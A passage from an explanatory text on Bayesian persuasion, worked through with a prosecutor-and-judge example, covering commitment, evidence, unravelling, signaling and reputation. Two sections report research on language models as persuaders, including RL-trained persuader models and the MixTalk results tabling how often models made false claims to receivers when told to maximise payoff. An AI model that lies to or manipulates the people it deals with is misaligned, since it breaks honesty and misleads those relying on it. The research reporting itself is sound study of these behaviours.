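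A sender can also commit without writing a report. Kamenica describes a model by Edward Lazear in which the police decide how predictable their speed traps should be. Suppose ten officers can each patrol one mile of a 100-mile road, and drivers speed on any mile where the chance of meeting an officer is below 20 percent. If the officers spread out at random, the chance is 10 percent everywhere and drivers speed on all 100 miles. If the officers always patrol the same ten miles, drivers slow down only there. If they announce a 50-mile stretch and patrol at random within it, the chance rises to 20 percent on that stretch, and drivers slow down on all 50 miles. This solution is the same as the prosecutor's when the prior is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2.

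### When to reveal nothing, everything or something

The shape of the graph determines how much a committed sender reveals. If the graph is concave, every line between two of its points lies on or below it, so spreading out the receiver's beliefs can't help the sender and he reveals nothing. If the graph is convex, every such line lies on or above it, so he spreads her beliefs as far as possible by revealing everything. Many graphs, including the prosecutor's, are neither concave nor convex.

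Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that works when there are too many states to draw a graph. The sender gains from persuasion when there is some information he would want to share if he had it, and the receiver strictly prefers her default action at the prior, so that slightly bad news doesn't change what she does. Good news then sometimes leads her to an action he prefers, while the bad news that has to balance it leaves her action unchanged. When the receiver has finitely many actions, she almost always has this strict preference.

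When the sender reveals something but not everything, the court case shows two features common to many solutions. The judge acquits only defendants she is certain are innocent, because the prosecutor could have won more convictions if any guilty defendants had i reports. When she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because the prosecutor could also have won more convictions if she were any more confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a car dealer who wants to sell to as many customers as possible. The dealer should tell some customers frankly that the car is not for them, because his frankness makes the others just willing to buy. Like the judge, the buyers are no better off for having the information.

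Their example of a lobbyist gives all-or-nothing answers. A politician wants her policy a to equal the socially best policy ω, and a lobbyist wants it to equal αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed extreme position. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the lobbyist's wishes move with the facts. The politician chooses the policy she expects to be best, m. With squared losses, the only part of the lobbyist's payoff that a study can change on average is

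(2α − 1)m²

This is convex in m when α is above one half, so the lobbyist funds a study that reveals everything. Below one half it is concave and he funds none. How extreme ω* is doesn't affect his choice, because its average effect on his payoff is the same whatever the study finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this fits badly with the many industry-funded studies that favour the industry. If funding such studies benefits lobbyists, the policymakers may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be able to distort the results, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example.

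If α is 1 and a constant bias replaces the fixed position, the sender is Crawford and Sobel's adviser. With commitment, he would reveal everything, however large his bias. He was vague in the last section only because he could not commit.

Closer preferences lead to more disclosure in the lobbyist's case but less in the court case. If the judge convicts once her belief that the defendant is guilty reaches a threshold q, a lower q brings her preferences closer to those of a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. The prosecutor's best test then leads to a conviction with probability 0.3/q, and the rest of the table follows from Bayes' rule.

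| Judge's threshold q | Chance that an innocent defendant gets g | Convictions per 1,000 | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 333 | 33 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 600 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 750 | 450 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1,000 | 700 |

A lenient judge is easier to persuade, so the prosecutor tells her less, and at a threshold of 0.3 he tells her nothing. He gives a strict judge an almost perfectly accurate test. Closer preferences have two opposite effects on how much the sender reveals. He gains more from informing a receiver who responds as he would like, but he also needs to reveal less to get the action he wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that either effect can be larger, although the sender is never worse off when the receiver's preferences move towards his.

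### Where commitment comes from

A real prosecutor can hide a test result, or order another test if he dislikes the first. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that neither possibility damages the model as much as it seems to. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and he will want to disclose evidence unfavourable to the accused anyway. A second test would not help him, because after result g he already has his conviction, and after result i the judge is certain of innocence and no further evidence could change her mind.

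The *Brady* rule can also hurt the prosecutor, because he has to report evidence of innocence even if it comes from an unexpected witness. The 60 percent solution therefore assumes that he controls which evidence exists.

The model applies even though no prosecutor can order a test that finds the whole truth. One can define the state as the result of the best available test, and the prosecutor then chooses how much information about that result to reveal.

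Commitment can also come from other sources. A school commits by publishing its grading policy. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling any patients, so a drug company can't quietly change the design when it dislikes the results. A soft-drink maker that runs a public taste test can't misreport the result, because the public sees it. Provable evidence and a reputation to protect can also substitute for commitment. Arieli and Stewart (2025) find in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* that, under general conditions, a sender who privately gathers evidence and discloses it verifiably can get the payoff it would get with full commitment.

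### When the prosecutor can rewrite the report

These arguments don't cover cases in which the law works only some of the time. Suppose that the laboratory's report reaches the judge unchanged with probability c. Otherwise, the prosecutor learns the truth and secretly replaces the report with one of his own. The judge knows c and which test the prosecutor ordered, but she can't tell a genuine report from a replacement.

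If g leads to conviction, every rewritten report will be a g. A guilty defendant still always gets g. An innocent one gets it with probability

(1 − c) + cx

where x is the official test's error rate for innocent people. The judge convicts after g only if this probability is at most 3/7, which requires

x ≤ 1 − 4/(7c)

The right-hand side is zero or more only when c is at least 4/7, about 0.57. At exactly 4/7, the official test has to be perfect. Above that level, the prosecutor can make up for his own interference by ordering a more accurate test. If c is 0.8, he lets the official test err for 2/7 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7. His rewriting brings the share of innocent defendants reported guilty back up to 3/7, and the judge still convicts 60 percent of the time.

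If c is below 4/7, even a perfect test is not enough to get a conviction. When c is 0.5, the prosecutor himself sends g for half of the innocent defendants, so the judge's belief in guilt after g is 0.3 / 0.65, or 0.46. She acquits everyone, and his payoff falls from 0.6 to 0. Adding more possible messages would not help him, because whenever he rewrote a report, he would choose one of the messages that led to conviction most often, and at least one of those messages would leave her belief below 0.5.

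In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) solve this problem for any sender who cares only about the receiver's action. One of their conditions, which gives the same cut-off, is that the sender's favourite messages must be common enough in each state to include every rewritten report. In the court case, g reports on innocent defendants make up 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of all cases, and rewritten reports on innocent defendants make up 0.7(1 − c). The condition therefore holds for innocent defendants exactly when c is at least 4/7.

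They also show that such sudden drops are common. Unless the sender could get his favourite outcome by revealing every state truthfully, there is some prior and some level of credibility at which a tiny loss of credibility greatly reduces his payoff. But the drop rarely happens at full credibility, so a sender whose commitment is nearly perfect usually gets nearly the full commitment payoff. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* shows that this usually holds in every equilibrium, not just the sender's favourite one.

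The judge gets 0.7 whether c is high or low, so weaker commitment neither helps nor harms her, but other receivers can gain from it. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank for a report on the economy, which is good or bad with equal probability. The firm makes a large investment, counted as 2, if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is good. It invests nothing if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is bad. Otherwise, it makes a small investment, counted as 1.

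| Chance that the bank resists the leader | What the leader asks for | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A report that is right three times in four | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | Full revelation | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Below 2/3 | Nothing useful | 1 | 1/4 |

With a fully independent bank, the firm does no better than it would with no report. If the bank is somewhat less independent, the leader has to ask for a more accurate report in order to be believed, and the firm keeps part of the benefit. The judge in the prosecutor example gets no such benefit, because the prosecutor's bad news was already as informative as it could be.

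### How often commitment is worth having

The prosecutor gains 0.6 from full commitment, but some senders gain nothing. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) shows that, with finitely many states and actions and for almost all payoffs, commitment has value if and only if the committed sender gains by randomising, which means sending different messages in the same state. The prosecutor randomises when he sends g for some innocent defendants and i for others.

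To see why, suppose the sender's best rule doesn't randomise. Except in knife-edge cases, the receiver then strictly prefers the action that each message leads to, so she would still take it if the sender occasionally used the message in one more state. If in some state he preferred the action that another message produces, he could gain by sometimes sending that message instead, so his rule would not have been the best one. He therefore never wants to switch, and the same rule works as cheap talk.

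The assumption of finitely many states and actions matters. In Crawford and Sobel's model, which has a continuum of both, an adviser who could commit would reveal everything. Doing so involves no randomising, yet he can't do it by talk alone.

Kamenica and Lin apply their result to schools. If a school gains by committing to a grading policy, such as a cap on average grades, its ideal policy must be unfair in that it gives different grades to students who are identical in every respect that matters to the school or to employers.

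They also measure how often commitment has no value. If every payoff is an independent draw between 0 and 1, and the receiver has n actions, the share of cases in which commitment is worthless is at least 1/nⁿ and approaches 1/nⁿ as the number of states grows. With many states, commitment is worthless in about a quarter of cases when the receiver has two actions, and in about 4 percent when the receiver has three.

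The quarter arises because, when there are many states, a sender has no use for commitment only if he can get his favourite action in every state just by asking for it. The receiver agrees to a request if that action is best for her on average across the states in which he makes it. With random payoffs and two actions, she agrees to each request with probability one half, and to both with probability one quarter. Real preferences are not random draws, so these shares describe the space of possible games, not how often lawyers or lobbyists would benefit. Commitment can be worthless even when the two sides disagree. If the prior were 0.7, the judge would convict everyone without evidence, so the prosecutor would need no commitment and the judge would learn nothing.

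### Commitment in the laboratory

The experiment by Fréchette and colleagues tests these predictions with people. A computer draws one ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver guesses its colour and earns $2 if she is right, and the sender earns $2 if she guesses red. Red corresponds to guilt and has a prior of one third. As in their model, the sender announces a plan and may secretly revise it after seeing the ball. The public plan applies with probability ρ, which is set at 20, 80 or 100 percent.

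In half of the treatments the sender could send any message, and in the other half she could only tell the truth or stay silent. With full commitment, both rules should lead to the same result. A sender who can say anything should always report a red ball as red, and report a blue ball as red half the time. A sender who can't lie should never reveal that a ball is red, and should stay silent about a blue ball half the time. The receiver then learns the same thing from silence as she would from the message "red" under the other rule.

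With less commitment, the two rules should lead to opposite results. By the same calculation as for c, a sender who can lie persuades nobody once ρ falls below one half. A sender who can't lie ends up revealing everything, because without commitment she would always show a red ball, so the receiver can infer from her silence that the ball is blue.

The table gives preliminary results that Fréchette and colleagues presented in October 2017, from 384 subjects who each played 25 paid rounds. It shows the correlation between the ball and the guess in the last 15 rounds, which is 0 when the receiver learns nothing and 1 when she learns everything. The fourth column shows what the correlation would be if a perfect Bayesian replaced the real receivers, so it reflects only the senders' behavior.

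| Messages | Commitment ρ | Theory | Real senders, Bayesian receiver | Real senders and receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Anything | 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Anything | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Truth or silence | 20% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Truth or silence | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Truth or silence | 100% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could not. The senders also seem to have understood the purpose of commitment. When they could lie and ρ was 80 percent, their public plans scored 0.43 for informativeness, while their secret revisions scored 0.

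The effects differed in size from the predictions, especially with full commitment, where the two rules should have given the same correlation but gave 0.67 and 0.21. Senders who could lie erred mainly on red balls, reporting "red" for only 74 percent of them instead of the predicted 100. They also reported "red" for 44 percent of blue balls, a little less than the predicted 50. If all their plans are pooled, a Bayesian receiver who gets a report of "red" should put the chance that the ball is red at 46 percent, which is not enough to persuade her. Senders who could not lie mostly revealed too much. In about a third of the data, they showed nearly every red ball and hid most of the blue ones. That would be natural for someone without commitment, but it lets any receiver who thinks about what silence means infer that a hidden ball is probably blue.

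In a 2022 article, Fréchette and colleagues report that subjects reacted to commitment in line with the theory's main qualitative predictions, but that some senders revealed too much when they could not lie and too little when they could. The article attributes this to *commitment blindness*.

Receivers also made errors. The word "blue" made them 11 to 18 percentage points less likely to guess red, even after allowing for what the sender's plan implied about the ball. Another treatment changed the payoffs so that a receiver should guess red only if she was at least 75 percent sure. Senders who could lie should then have become much more informative, raising the correlation from 0.50 to 0.79. The correlation rose only from 0.34 to 0.45 when calculated for a Bayesian receiver, and it did not rise with the real receivers.

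### Language models as persuaders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, apply the model to arguments in ordinary language instead of coloured balls. They took claims on disputed topics from four collections of human debates and had one language model try to persuade another of each claim. The senders included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all since overtaken by newer models, and the receiver was the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The receiver chose one of seven positions on the claim, and the sender scored higher the closer that choice was to the position it argued for. Conversations lasted either one round or several.

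Cheng and You mainly measured the *persuasion gain*, the sender's score after the conversation minus its score at the receiver's starting belief. In the longer conversations, they also measured how much each message revealed about the state, given everything already said. Stronger models made larger gains. They then trained small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. They report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct made gains comparable to those of much larger models, and that it also improved with receivers it had not trained against.

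The receiver is the weak point of this design as a test of Bayesian persuasion. Cheng and You asked 45 people to check 149 of the conversations, and they found that the receiver's changes of mind were reasonable in direction and size. This is a weaker property than Bayes plausibility, because a receiver can make a sensible-looking change after every message and still drift towards the sender's side on average, which no Bayesian receiver would do. A high average gain can come from a well-designed choice of information or from a receiver who is too easily persuaded. Comparing the receiver's average belief after the conversations with its prior would help distinguish the two.

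The training set-up also differs from the prosecutor example in its order of events. The sender model learns the state first and then writes its message, as in cheap talk. The receiver model sees the message, the prior and its own payoffs, but no rule for what the sender would have written in other states. The gains therefore measure how persuasive a model's messages are, but not what the model could achieve with commitment.

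Having the sender state its disclosure rule at the start of the conversation would not, on its own, create commitment. Suppose the prosecutor tells the judge, "I accuse every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones." If she believes him, she convicts whenever he accuses, so he accuses everyone. She cannot verify the rule or the accusation, and he faces no penalty for lying about either, so her belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3. A receiver model that acted on the stated rule would be trusting the sender without any justification in the game.

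Stating a rule helps only if something makes the sender follow it often enough, which in the court case means at least four times in seven. For a language model, the constraint might be a program that draws the message from the stated rule, a log that the receiver can inspect, or fixed weights whose behaviour others have already measured.

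## Credibility from evidence, cost and repeated dealings

Most prosecutors cannot bind themselves to a test in advance, but they can often prove part of what they know, a false claim may harm them, and they will face the same judge again. Each of these can make a claim believable without commitment.

### Evidence, and what silence gives away

Suppose the prosecutor knows the truth and, whenever the defendant is guilty, holds a document that proves it. He can show or withhold the document, but he can't forge one. If he never showed it, the judge's belief in guilt would stay at 0.3 and she would acquit everyone, so he shows it whenever he has it. Since he then stays silent only when the defendant is innocent, her belief in guilt after silence falls to 0. The truth is fully revealed, she convicts 30 percent of defendants, and both players get 0.3 more than under cheap talk.

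Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call it *unravelling*. It takes more steps when there are more than two states. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) describes it with a seller who knows the quality of his product and a buyer who orders more when she expects higher quality. Suppose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, the buyer orders as many units as the quality she expects, and every seller can prove his quality.

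1. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would expect 3. Sellers with a quality of 4 or 5 would sell more by proving it.
2. Silence would then come only from qualities 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the seller with quality 3 would also prove it.
3. The average quality of the silent sellers would drop to 1.5, and the seller with quality 2 would speak up.
4. Only quality 1 is left, and the buyer reads silence as the worst case.

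If sellers of different qualities all kept quiet, the best of them would be above the group's average and would gain by disclosing their quality. So the buyer learns the quality in every equilibrium, even if the market doesn't go through the steps above one at a time.

This argument requires the buyer to respond to every small improvement in her beliefs. Titova and Zhang point out that a receiver with only a few possible actions may not do so. A prosecutor who is already getting a conviction gains nothing by giving more precise evidence. Disclosure unravels in the court example because the judge acquits by default. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.7, there would also be an equilibrium in which the prosecutor shows her no evidence and she convicts everyone.

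### When silence is ambiguous

Unravelling also requires the receiver to know that the sender has evidence. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) cites a 1985 paper by Dye for the point that silence becomes ambiguous when evidence may be missing. Suppose that half of the sellers at each quality level have proof. Of 100 sellers, the 50 without proof must stay silent, and their average quality is 3. Another 20 have proof that their quality is 1 or 2, and hide it. The 70 silent sellers have an average quality of 180/70, or about 2.57. A seller with quality 2 does better by staying silent and a seller with quality 3 does better by showing proof, so this is an equilibrium. If 90 percent of sellers have proof, only those with quality 1 hide it, and a silent seller sells 1.71 units.

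In the court case, missing evidence hurts both the prosecutor and the judge. If the prosecutor has proof against only 80 percent of guilty defendants, the judge convicts 24 percent of all defendants. Another 6 percent are guilty but go free, because when the prosecutor presents no proof, the judge puts the probability of guilt at only about 0.08.

Naive receivers also help sellers benefit from staying silent. Suppose all sellers have proof of their quality, but half of the buyers assume that a silent seller has average quality, 3, while the other half reason correctly. If sellers with qualities 1 and 2 hide their proof, the careful buyers order 1.5 units from a silent seller and the naive ones order 3. The average order is 2.25, more than the 2 units that the seller with quality 2 would get by showing proof, so that seller stays silent.

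Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory sender-receiver game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback, so withholding was a sensible response. In the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, receivers also learned less than a Bayesian would have when senders could only tell the truth or stay silent. These results support making some disclosures compulsory, which would be unnecessary if unravelling always worked.

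### Reaching the commitment payoff with evidence

With unravelling, the prosecutor gets a conviction rate of 30 percent, half of what he could get with commitment. With only two states, he can't use evidence to do better. To reach 60 percent, he would need the judge to convict three in seven innocent defendants. But if some message led her to convict an innocent defendant, he would send it for every innocent defendant, and she would no longer believe it.

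An earlier paper with the same title, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022), changes the example so that guilt comes in degrees. The state is now a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the judge wants to convict anyone at 0.7 or above. As before, 30 percent of defendants are guilty by her standard. The prosecutor can make and prove any true statement, however vague. He proves "at least 0.4" whenever that is true, and "at most 0.4" otherwise. Half of the defendants between 0.4 and 1 are above 0.7, so the judge is just willing to convict after the first statement, and she convicts 60 percent of all defendants.

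The prosecutor has no reason to deviate. If the defendant is above 0.4, the prosecutor already gets a conviction. If the defendant is below 0.4, the prosecutor can't prove otherwise, and the judge responds to any unexpected vague statement by assuming that the defendant is one she would acquit.

The judge still convicts 3/7 of the innocent, those between 0.4 and 0.7. A provable fact about each defendant now determines which innocent defendants she convicts, whereas chance determined this with commitment. The fact doesn't have to affect the judge's payoff, which depends only on whether the defendant is above or below 0.7. Suppose that guilt is all-or-nothing again, but that every guilty defendant and exactly 3/7 of the innocent own a coat like the one seen at the crime scene. The prosecutor then gets his 60 percent conviction rate by proving that a defendant owns such a coat. Titova and Zhang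 prove a general result of this kind for evidence whose availability is partly random.

The prosecutor can reach a 60 percent conviction rate only if the facts divide the innocent finely enough. If the innocent fall into seven provable groups, each containing 10 percent of all defendants, he can include three of those groups with the 30 percent who are guilty. If they fall into two groups of 35 percent, including one would leave the judge with more innocent people than guilty ones, so the conviction rate stays at 30 percent. Titova and Zhang show that, when the receiver has two actions, the sender's shortfall becomes negligible as the probability of each state shrinks to zero.

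When the receiver has more than two actions, the conditions are stricter. For a sender who ranks the actions in the same way in every state, Titova and Zhang prove that evidence can deliver the commitment payoff if and only if some commitment solution has two properties:

- it does not randomise, so each state leads to one action;
- in every state, the sender gets at least what he would get by proving the state exactly.

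The second property can fail. A seller who can commit might do best by getting a medium-sized order in nearly every state. Without commitment, a seller with an excellent product would prove its quality and get a large order, and the remaining products might then be too poor on average to get a medium one.

An example from Gentzkow and Kamenica satisfies both properties. Quality is rescaled to be uniformly distributed from 0 to 48. The buyer places a small order if she expects quality of at least 16 and a large one if she expects at least 32. The seller gets 1 from a small order and 3 from a large one. The seller's best plan is to prove whichever of three statements is true: quality is below 8, it is between 11 and 21, or it is either between 8 and 11 or above 21. The last statement implies an average quality of exactly 32, so the buyer places a large order. The seller's average payoff is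 about 2.08, compared with 1.33 under full revelation.

These results show that a sender with evidence can get the commitment payoff, but they don't guarantee it. In Titova's court case, full unravelling is also an equilibrium, and the worst one for the prosecutor. If the judge reads "at least 0.4" as an admission that the defendant is below 0.7, the prosecutor has to prove 0.7 every time, and the conviction rate returns to 30 percent. The conviction rate therefore depends on how suspicious the judge is of vague statements. Her payoff is 1 if she insists on exact statements and 0.7 if she accepts the vague one the prosecutor prefers.

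### Tests that the judge never sees

In Titova's model, the sender already knows the state. Arieli and Stewart study a sender who doesn't, and who gathers evidence in secret. An example is a prosecutor who orders tests privately and shows the judge only the results he likes. He can't forge a result, but the judge doesn't know how many tests he was able to run. A drug company that chooses which trials to include in its application is in a similar position.

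In their equilibrium, the prosecutor runs the same test as many times as he can and shows the judge one g if he gets any. The judge allows for this, so the test has to be more accurate than the one he would use with commitment. Suppose he can run one or two tests with equal probability, and the test always gives g for a guilty defendant and gives it with probability x for an innocent one. An innocent defendant then gets at least one g with probability

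½x + ½(1 − (1 − x)²)

This must equal 3/7, so x is about 0.32 instead of 0.43. If the judge took a g at face value, her belief in guilt would rise to 0.57. Because the prosecutor may be hiding an i, it rises only to 0.5, and the conviction rate is again 60 percent.

One condition of Arieli and Stewart's result is that the receiver has a response, optimal under some belief, that the sender never prefers to the actions in the commitment solution. The receiver uses this response to discourage unexpected disclosures. Such a response always exists when the sender ranks actions the same way in every state, and in the court case it is acquittal. In the basic model, the judge may acquit even when the prosecutor shows her an unexpected test that proves guilt. Arieli and Stewart also give a version in which she must accept such proof. The court case meets that version's conditions too, because the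 judge already convicts every guilty defendant, so the proof would gain the prosecutor nothing.

The other condition is that the sender can always run at least one test. If he sometimes can't, the judge must acquit whenever he presents no result, because otherwise the sender would always stay silent. Some guilty defendants then go free, which never happens in the 60 percent solution. In the court case, even a tiny chance of having no test therefore keeps the conviction rate below 60 percent, but the loss is proportional to that chance. If the chance is 10 percent, the best conviction rate is 0.9 × 60, or 54 percent.

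### Messages that cost the wrong sender more

Some facts, such as how productive a worker will be, are impossible to prove directly. In Spence's model, education can reveal productivity even if it teaches nothing useful. In an example from the University of Ferrara's teaching slides, *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model*, a low-productivity worker produces 1 and a high-productivity worker produces 2. Education e costs the low-productivity worker e and the high-productivity worker e/2. Employers can't see productivity, so they pay 2 to anyone with at least e* of education and 1 to everyone else.

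A low type who gets the education earns 2 − e*, and he earns 1 without it. He stays away if

2 − e* ≤ 1, or e* ≥ 1

A high type gets the education if

2 − e*/2 ≥ 1, or e* ≤ 2

So for any e* between 1 and 2, only high types get the education, and employers are right to pay them more. If education cost both types the same, no level of e* would strictly separate them. LSE's lecture notes on the model, *Signaling and Screening* (2009), state the general requirement that the signal must cost less for more productive workers.

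Employers learn the same thing at every e* in this range, but higher levels cost the high types more. A high type keeps 1.5 when e* is 1 but only 1 when e* is 2, the same as a low type. Even the cheapest signal may leave every worker worse off than no signal. If 60 percent of workers are high types and nobody gets any education, employers pay everyone the average of 1.6, which is more than either type keeps with signaling. But this outcome isn't stable if an employer will pay 2 for a level of education that only high types would choose. Autor concludes in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* that a free market can produce too much information, because what the signal reveals may not be worth its cost. This conclusion depends on the information having no productive use. Some spending on signals could be worthwhile for an employer like Rayco, which needs to know Sally's ability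 in order to give her the right job.

In court, the penalty for making an accusation has to depend on whether the defendant is guilty, since the prosecutor values a conviction equally in both cases. Suppose accusing an innocent person brings an expected penalty of d, whatever the verdict. If d is above 1, the prosecutor never gains from a false accusation, so the judge can believe every accusation and convicts 30 percent of defendants.

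If d is below 1, there is an equilibrium in which the prosecutor accuses all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting an accused defendant, and she convicts with probability d. A false accusation gains the prosecutor nothing on average, so he is willing to make it only some of the time. When d is 0.5, the judge convicts half of the 60 percent of defendants he accuses, and half of those she convicts are innocent. The conviction rate is 30 percent, as with a larger penalty, but the prosecutor's average payoff is 0.15 instead of 0.3, and the judge's is 0.7 instead of 1. Both would be better off with a penalty large enough to stop him from lying.

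### What a lie costs when the players meet again

The prospect of future cases can deter lying without a formal penalty. Suppose the prosecutor faces a new defendant in each period, with the same prior and payoffs, and the judge learns the truth after each verdict. She believes him until she catches him in a lie. From then on they play the babbling equilibrium, in which she ignores everything he says.

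Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next case. It is lower if the prosecutor is impatient or might soon leave his job. By staying honest, he gets an average of 0.3 in each future case, which is worth 0.3δ/(1 − δ) today. If he lies about an innocent defendant, he gains 1 now and nothing afterwards. Honesty is an equilibrium if

0.3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77

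More generally, if a lie gains G once and costs L in every later period, δ must be at least G/(G + L).

If the judge discovers a lie only with probability k, the condition in the court case becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 0.3k)

The prosecutor then needs a discount factor of at least 0.87 if she discovers half of his lies and at least 0.97 if she discovers a tenth of them. If she never learns the truth, no discount factor is high enough. She also has to remember what he claimed and know that she is dealing with the same person. A prosecutor who can move to a district where nobody knows his record has much less to lose by lying.

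Repetition doesn't automatically produce the 60 percent conviction rate, even for a very patient prosecutor. Suppose each judge cares only about her own case, and everyone sees all past claims and the truth about them. As in a single round of cheap talk, at least one message the prosecutor uses in each case leads to acquittal. He sometimes sends that message when the defendant is innocent, so no other message can give him a higher total payoff in that situation, counting future cases. Any convictions he gains by lying must therefore reduce his future payoff by at least as much, because judges trust him less. Innocent defendants add nothing to his average payoff, so it can't exceed 0.3.

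The prosecutor may do better if the judges think he might be someone who always follows a fixed rule, because he then gains by acting that way. Arieli and Stewart cite models by Best and Quigley and by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti in which, under some conditions, a cheap-talk sender with a reputation to maintain gets the commitment payoff, at least approximately.

### Language models whose claims can be partly checked

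Job applications and insurance claims usually mix facts that the reader can check with assertions that she can't. Mahmud and colleagues built the game MixTalk to study how language models behave in such settings. The sender sees a list of 12 or 24 attributes, each with a value from 0 to 4, and the receiver has tools for checking half of them. For some attributes, the sender scores more when the receiver's estimate is accurate, and for others when it is high. The sender chooses which attributes to make claims about and adds a short statement in ordinary language. Each claim reduces the sender's payoff. The receiver can make a limited number of checks, which reduce her payoff and are sometimes unreliable, and then estimates every attribute. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that game.

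The game therefore combines evidence with costs, but each episode stands alone, so a sender has no reputation to protect. Mahmud and colleagues used five models from 2025, all since surpassed by newer ones. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, in stories about recruitment, medical insurance claims and used cars. There were 30 versions of the game, and each pair played 90 episodes at each size. The table gives the results for the smaller games, where payoffs run from −1 to 1. The last three columns show how much the sender left out, how far its claims departed from the truth on attributes the receiver could check, and how far they departed from it on the other attributes. All three weight each attribute by its importance to the sender.

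| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Left out | False, checkable | False, uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

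Lying about checkable facts doesn't seem to have paid much. GPT-5-mini did it about a fifth as much as Grok and earned the same as a sender. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims at all and earned only 0.06 less than the best sender. In the larger games, Kimi lied about checkable facts as much as before, but receivers caught it more often, and Grok overtook it. (The prompt told every sender to maximise its payoff and to engage in persuasion, so the lies say little about what these models would do without such an instruction.)

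Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". Four of the five models fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1-mini was weak in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a general rule. GPT-4.1-mini's negative score as a receiver came mostly from overspending on checks. Its estimates were about as accurate as the other models', but it spent more than twice as much on checks as the next-highest spender.

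Unravelling depends on receivers treating silence as bad news, which means estimating an omitted attribute below its prior average. In the smaller games, the models lowered their estimates only slightly, by 0.03 to 0.10 on the study's weighted measure. In the larger games, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini did not lower them at all. This resembles the insufficient scepticism that Jin and colleagues found in people, but it isn't clearly a mistake here, because senders pay to make claims and may omit an attribute just to save money.

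To isolate the effect of verification, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok send messages to GPT-5-mini under two further sets of rules. When claims were free and GPT-5-mini could check nothing, false claims rose sharply and its estimates were least accurate. Its estimates were most accurate when it automatically saw the true value of every attribute Grok disclosed. False claims largely disappeared under this rule, but Grok left out more and disclosed mainly what was favourable.

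Better use of checks also helped the receiver. Mahmud and colleagues recorded how often the most successful receiver in each episode used its tools, and put those figures in Grok's prompt with a suggested spending limit. Grok's average payoff as a receiver rose by 6.5 percent in the larger games, mainly because it spent almost 19 percent less on checks. Its estimates remained as accurate as before.

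## Receivers who do not update by Bayes' rule

In the court case so far, the prosecutor could influence which evidence reached the judge, but the judge interpreted it herself. Often both sides already have the evidence and disagree about how to interpret it. A closing speech at a trial, for example, adds no facts but tries to change how the jury interprets the ones it has heard.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a receiver who needs help with this interpretation. She has a prior over the states, and she and the sender both see some data h. She also has a *default* explanation d, which gives the probability of h in each state. The sender proposes another explanation, m. The receiver compares how well the two explanations fit, where

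fit(m) = sum over states ω of prior(ω) × Pr(h | ω, m)

An explanation's fit is the probability that it gave to the data before anyone saw them. The receiver adopts the sender's explanation, m, if it fits at least as well as her default, d, and then applies Bayes' rule as if m were true. Her mistake is in how she chooses the explanation, because she considers only her default and whatever the sender proposes, and ignores that he chose his explanation after seeing the data.

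In one example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and her next three succeeded. An investor starts out thinking that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If he assumes that a single rate applied throughout, he puts the chance that her next company succeeds at 57 percent. A persuader tells him that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises his estimate to 80 percent. He adopts this story, even if the rate never changed, because the data have a probability of 8.3 percent under it and only 1.7 percent under a single rate.

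### How far an explanation can move a belief

If the receiver adopts m, Bayes' rule gives

posterior(ω) = prior(ω) × Pr(h | ω, m) / fit(m)

The probability in the numerator can't exceed 1, and fit(m) can't be lower than fit(d), or she would have kept her default. Therefore

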